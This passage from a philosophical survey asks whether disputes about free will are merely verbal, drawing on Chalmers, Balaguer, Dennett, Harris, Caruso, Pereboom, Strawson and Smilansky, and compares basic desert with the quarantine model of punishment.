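James also described a dispute that was only about words. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. He is first to the north of it, then to the east, the south and the west, but he never gets behind it. Once people notice both facts, they have nothing left to argue about.

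Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, starts from this case and proposes banning the disputed word to see whether the two sides can still state a disagreement that was part of their original one. Two jurors who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may find, without the word "planet", that they agree on all the astronomical facts. The test can fail if a word expresses an idea so basic that no other words can express it. For instance, in a language whose only moral word was "good", banning it could leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement.

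Chalmers thinks a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between one pair of people and substantive between another. If we ban "free will", some pairs will still disagree about whether people whose actions are determined are morally responsible. Others will agree that determinism leaves people with some responsibility but not enough to justify punishment for its own sake, and will differ only about how much responsibility "free will" requires. He suggests that the compatibilist J. J. C. Smart and the skeptic Pereboom may be such a pair. He says that for van Inwagen, the dispute is more about the ability to do otherwise.

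### The missed putt

Van Inwagen can state the disagreement without the term "free will". He can say that if Ana's actions were determined, she was not able to leave the notes, and Vihvelin can say that she was still able to. In a 2008 paper, van Inwagen insisted that both sides use "able" in its ordinary English sense, so one of them has a fact wrong. He objected to talk of "compatibilist free will" and "libertarian free will" as if these were two different things.

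Balaguer, in *The Metaphysical Irrelevance of the Compatibilism Debate*, takes nearly the opposite view. If astronomers found a new object beyond Pluto and two linguists argued about whether the word "planet" applies to it, settling their argument would teach us nothing more about the solar system. Balaguer thinks the argument about whether free will is compatible with determinism is much like this. We can try to find out which kinds of freedom people have, such as the freedom to do what they want or the freedom to make undetermined choices. Deciding which of these is "free will" tells us only about the term, and he says the same about "could have done otherwise". Balaguer, like James, thinks the dispute about how Ana actually makes decisions is with libertarians, who deny that the past settles everything people do.

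An exchange between the American compatibilist Daniel Dennett and the neuroscientist Sam Harris supports Balaguer. They discussed the philosopher J. L. Austin, who missed a very short putt and insisted that he could have holed it in exactly the same conditions. Dennett (2017) replies in his review *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"*, first published in 2014, that we can test such a claim only by watching Austin play other putts in slightly different conditions. In the same sense, a car going 60 miles an hour can go 80, but only if the driver presses the accelerator further.

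Harris (2014), in *The Marionette's Lament*, agrees that this is how we judge a golfer's ability, but adds that if every atom were in the same place, Austin would miss that putt a trillion times in a row. Dennett accepts that replays would come out the same. So they agree that Austin was good at short putts and was bound to miss this one. They disagree about whether it matters, when we blame people, that they were bound to act as they did.

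Van Inwagen could object that neither of them has said whether Austin was able to hole the putt. If "able" is one of Chalmers's basic words, that may be a real question, though nobody can put it in other terms. But in Ana's case, the question matters mostly because of what it would mean for blaming her, and people can argue about that directly.

### Suffering that helps nobody

The best candidate for a disagreement that remains under the ban is basic desert, the idea that people can deserve blame simply for what they did. Björnsson and Pereboom define this kind of desert as independent of any good the blame would do and of any rules people have agreed to live by.

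In his foreword to *Just Deserts* (2021), a debate between Dennett and the skeptic Gregg Caruso, Pereboom adapts an example from Kant. A man on a remote island brutally murders everybody else there. He is too full of hatred to reform, he cannot leave, and no one will ever visit. Punishing him would not protect or deter anyone, and the island no longer has a society whose rules need enforcing. Anyone who thinks he still deserves punishment seems to believe in basic desert.

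A milder version works for Ana. Suppose that many years later she lives alone on the other side of the world. The wallet's owner has died, and a week of misery would teach Ana nothing and help no one else. Is her having taken the money any reason to want her to go through that week?

Someone who believes in basic desert may say that it is a small reason, while Pereboom would say that it is no reason. They can state this disagreement without the words "free", "responsible" or "deserve". Björnsson and Pereboom's definition mentions only an expression of moral indignation, and some believers in basic desert would ask for less than a week of misery. These believers would still think that Ana had it coming, and Pereboom would not.

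Balaguer would apply his argument here too. Suppose we know that people are "Hume-responsible", which requires only the freedom to do what they want, and that they are not "libertarian-responsible". He thinks that asking which of these is moral responsibility is again asking what a term means. Asking which is fair wouldn't help either, because each kind of responsibility has its own kind of fairness. He may be right that an answer would tell us nothing new about how Ana makes decisions. But the question about her week of misery is about what to want for her, and two people who knew the same facts about her and used every word the same way could still answer it differently.

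On Björnsson and Pereboom's account, even without basic desert, the owner could ask Ana why she did it and whether she thought it was right, demand an apology, and ask her to change.

Compatibilists disagree about basic desert. Björnsson and Pereboom count Nahmias among those who think that determined people can have the control it requires. But some philosophers call themselves compatibilists because they think determined people can be responsible in some other sense. Björnsson and Pereboom object that this standard makes virtually everyone a compatibilist, which would have to include most hard determinists. A hard determinist therefore substantively disagrees with Nahmias about Ana, but may differ from Smart only in vocabulary.

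### P. F. Strawson on resentment

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson, Galen Strawson's father, thought both sides were looking for the justification of blame in the wrong place. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he began with how people feel when others treat them well or badly. If a man treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way.

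Strawson noticed that two kinds of discovery make us stop resenting people. We may learn that someone meant no harm, because she didn't know what she was doing or somebody pushed her. Or we may learn that she is a small child or seriously disturbed, and start to see her as someone to manage, treat or train, which Strawson called the objective attitude. He argued that determinism gives us no reason to stop resenting people altogether on either ground, because it does not imply that someone who took money did so by accident, and it cannot imply that everybody is abnormal.

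He also thought that people could not give up resentment and gratitude altogether, because these feelings are part of caring about one another. If we could choose to give them up, he said, we could rationally decide only by asking what human life would gain or lose, and we could not answer that by finding out whether determinism is true.

Skeptics reply that Plum and Ernie are neither ignorant nor deranged, yet many people excuse them after learning how someone else arranged their crimes. Strawson's list of excuses may therefore be incomplete. His son Galen points out that even if we can't stop believing that people truly deserve blame, the belief may be false. Pereboom doubts that we need resentment as much as Strawson thought. The owner of the wallet could be sad and disappointed, and tell Ana so, without resenting her or treating her like a patient.

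Strawson makes it hard to believe that accepting determinism would, or should, end resentment between friends. But he gives little support to basic desert. If people need resentment to have close relationships, that is a benefit of resentment, and basic desert is not supposed to depend on such benefits. Strawson would answer that the practice of blaming people needs no outside justification, but that is unlikely to satisfy someone who has begun to doubt the practice.

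### Atlantis or the sun

Harris and Dennett's exchange began with Harris's book *Free Will* (2012). Harris accepts that voluntary acts differ from involuntary ones and thinks it wise to hold people responsible when this improves their behaviour. In his review, Dennett therefore called him "a compatibilist in everything but name" and said that the argument came down to who gets to decide how to use the term "free will".

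Harris replied that compatibilists had changed the subject. He imagines that nearly everyone believes in Atlantis, and some scholars announce that it is real because it is the island of Sicily. Sicily is worth studying, but it lacks what fascinated people about Atlantis, an advanced civilisation that sank beneath the sea. Harris thinks compatibilists likewise leave out what people care about in free will, the feeling that they could have done otherwise. Dennett instead compares free will to the sun, which people still believed in after they learned that it did not go round the earth.

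Which comparison is better depends partly on what people believe about free will, and the survey results are mixed. It also depends on how much of an idea can turn out to be false before we should give it up.

The philosopher Manuel Vargas treats these as separate questions. He thinks the ordinary idea of free will includes something that conflicts with determinism, as Harris says. But he recommends revising the idea, because praise and blame help people to recognise moral considerations and act on them, which people can do with the abilities that compatibilists describe. On this view, which he calls revisionism, whether to keep the word is partly a practical question. Chalmers also allows that a verbal dispute can matter when a word influences people's attitudes, as "torture" does. Telling a jury that Ana acted freely might make them harsher, even if they learned nothing new about her.

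Harris and Dennett do disagree about more than words. Harris says that hating wrongdoers is natural but irrational once we fully understand how they came to be who they are. He suggests that we could feel compassion for the murderer Jeffrey Dahmer, as we could for the six-year-old boy who would become him. The two are closer on punishment than Harris supposed. He thinks Dennett believes that some people deserve punishment for reasons that have little to do with its effects, but in his review Dennett justifies punishment by its effects and says that societies could not manage without it.

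Harris mocked compatibilism as the creed that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, later accepted this description, arguing that loving your strings involves protecting them from people who would turn you into a puppet.

### Dennett and Caruso on desert

In his book with Caruso, Dennett argues that your past does not control you, because to do so it would have to monitor what you do and adjust in response. Most people grow up able to control themselves, and he thinks it is fair to hold them to account. Caruso agrees that this ability is real and important, but denies that it is enough for basic desert. He asks Dennett whether it justifies retributive punishment, punishing people just because they have knowingly done wrong. Dennett calls retributivism "a hopeless muddle" and says he rejects it too.

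Yet Dennett keeps the word "deserve". If you break a promise to him without an excuse, he blames you for what you did and thinks you deserve it. Similarly, a footballer who commits a bad foul deserves a penalty. The referee considers only the foul, but the rule exists because it improves the game. Pereboom suggests in the foreword that judges could likewise consider only what an offender did, while the system they work in is justified by deterrence. *Responsibility in Question*, a review of the book, describes this kind of desert as a policy that has future benefits.

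Dennett might say of Ana's pointless week that the rules still call for a penalty, just as a referee must award one even when the match is already lost. But he justifies such rules only by what they do for people, so he is much closer to Caruso than to anyone who thinks Ana's suffering would be good in itself.

Pereboom thinks Dennett and Caruso are "substantively quite close" on the basics. They still disagree about manipulation arguments and how to treat criminals. Caruso doubts that talk of "just deserts" makes sense without its retributive connotations. Dennett thinks any defensible government must distinguish a culprit who deserves punishment from a madman it restrains for public safety. Part of this disagreement is about how talk of desert affects people, which researchers could investigate.

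### Quarantine and the criminal law

Pereboom and Caruso have to explain what a state may do to offenders who do not deserve to suffer. They argue by analogy with quarantine. Even if a person with a dangerous infection has done nothing wrong, the state may confine her because other people have a right to protect themselves. It may confine a violent offender for the same reason.

The comparison with quarantine also requires the state to use the least restrictive measure that will protect people, and to release offenders once they are no longer dangerous. Petty offences seldom call for prison, just as a cold doesn't call for quarantine. Just as health officials try to prevent outbreaks, Caruso wants governments to tackle causes of crime such as poverty, racism and poor education. He bases the model on self-defence rather than on what would have the best results overall.

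Stephen Morse, an American legal scholar, thinks that determinism gives the law no reason to change. J. G. Moore explains in *Criminal Responsibility and Causal Determinism* that, for Morse, responsibility requires the "capacity to grasp and be guided by good reason". Courts ask whether a defendant had this capacity and whether anyone coerced her, without asking whether her decision had causes. Morse considers it a basic error to treat causation as an excuse.

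Moore disagrees with Morse, relying on a manipulation case like Plum's, in which a hypnotist secretly makes a man called Nigel prefer robbing banks to studying law. Judges have not always read the law as Morse does. In *United States v. Grayson* (1978), the US Supreme Court said that a deterministic view of human conduct was inconsistent with the precepts underlying American criminal justice.

In a 2004 paper, Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen agreed with Morse about what the law requires but not about why people accept it. Pomona College's course notes, *Hard Determinism*, summarise their argument. The law requires only a capacity for rational behaviour, which is compatible with determinism, so nothing in neuroscience directly contradicts it. But Greene and Cohen think people accept this requirement because they imagine the rational mind as separate from the brain and free of physical causes.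 They predict that as neuroscience explains more of what people do, this belief will weaken, and people will give up retribution and punish only for the sake of good consequences.

Greene and Cohen's main example is Mr. Puppet, a criminal whose behaviour a scientist has deliberately shaped. They expect us to excuse him, and argue that we should then excuse everyone, since all behaviour has causes. Compatibilists can reply, as they did about Plum and Ernie, that we may be excusing him because of the scientist's involvement rather than because his behaviour had causes. Greene and Cohen's prediction also doesn't settle what Ana deserves, since people might give up or keep their belief in desert for bad reasons.

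The table applies the three approaches to the two thieves.

| Approach | What justifies the state in acting | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereboom and Caruso | Other people's right to protect themselves | She returns the money, and perhaps gets help with her debts | Treatment, and confinement only if nothing milder would protect people |
| Morse | She did wrong and could respond to reasons | A penalty that she deserves | An excuse, if he really could not respond to reasons |
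| Greene and Cohen | The good that punishment does | A penalty that will deter her and others | Treatment, since threats do not work on him |

Critics of the quarantine model point out that people can be quarantined for carrying a disease even if they haven't harmed anyone. The model therefore seems to allow a state to lock up dangerous people before they commit a crime. Its defenders can answer that predictions of violence are unreliable and that liberty matters a great deal. If predictions became very good, defenders would have to rely on the value of liberty alone.

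The model may also be too lenient. Suppose a man has murdered the only person he ever hated and will never hurt anyone again. Self-defence does not seem to justify confining him, yet releasing him might encourage others. Pereboom can welcome any deterrent effect of confining dangerous people, but this man is not dangerous. If the state confined him only to deter others, it would be using him as a tool, which Pereboom wants to avoid.

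Dennett asks whether people can have rights without responsibilities, and how anyone would enforce the model. In his review of Harris, he also warned against replacing punishment with indefinite involuntary therapy. A thief who would know when a fixed sentence ends may instead have to stay in treatment until the doctors are satisfied. Caruso's demand for the least restrictive measure is meant to prevent this, but someone still has to decide when a person is safe.

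The philosopher Saul Smilansky objects that if offenders do not deserve hardship, the state must compensate them for confinement by making it as pleasant as possible. He calls this "funishment" and says that it would be very expensive and deter hardly anyone. Defenders of quarantine reply that states do not owe quarantined patients luxury accommodation. But many of us think that a society owes something to people it confines for the sake of others, so the objection has some force.

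### Smilansky on shallowness

Smilansky criticises hard determinists about punishment, but he also thinks compatibilism is right as far as it goes but shallow. It would be a serious injustice to treat Ana as if she had no more control than Ben, or to fine a passenger who had left the wallet alone. So the distinctions compatibilists draw matter morally, even if determinism is true. But Ana did not make the circumstances that led her to use her control as she did. In Smilansky's view, this makes her a kind of victim, and punishing her is unjust in one way even if the court has observed every compatibilist distinction. He also thinks it is often good that most people do not see this clearly.

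Compatibilists can ask why tracing an action's causes further back should count as a deeper explanation of it. When Caruso says that our characters ultimately come from factors beyond our control, Dennett answers, "So what?", because people gradually learn to control more of what they think and do as they grow up. This is a good reason to think that Ana can run her own life, but a weaker reason to think that she deserves to suffer, since with better luck she would have become someone who returned the wallet.
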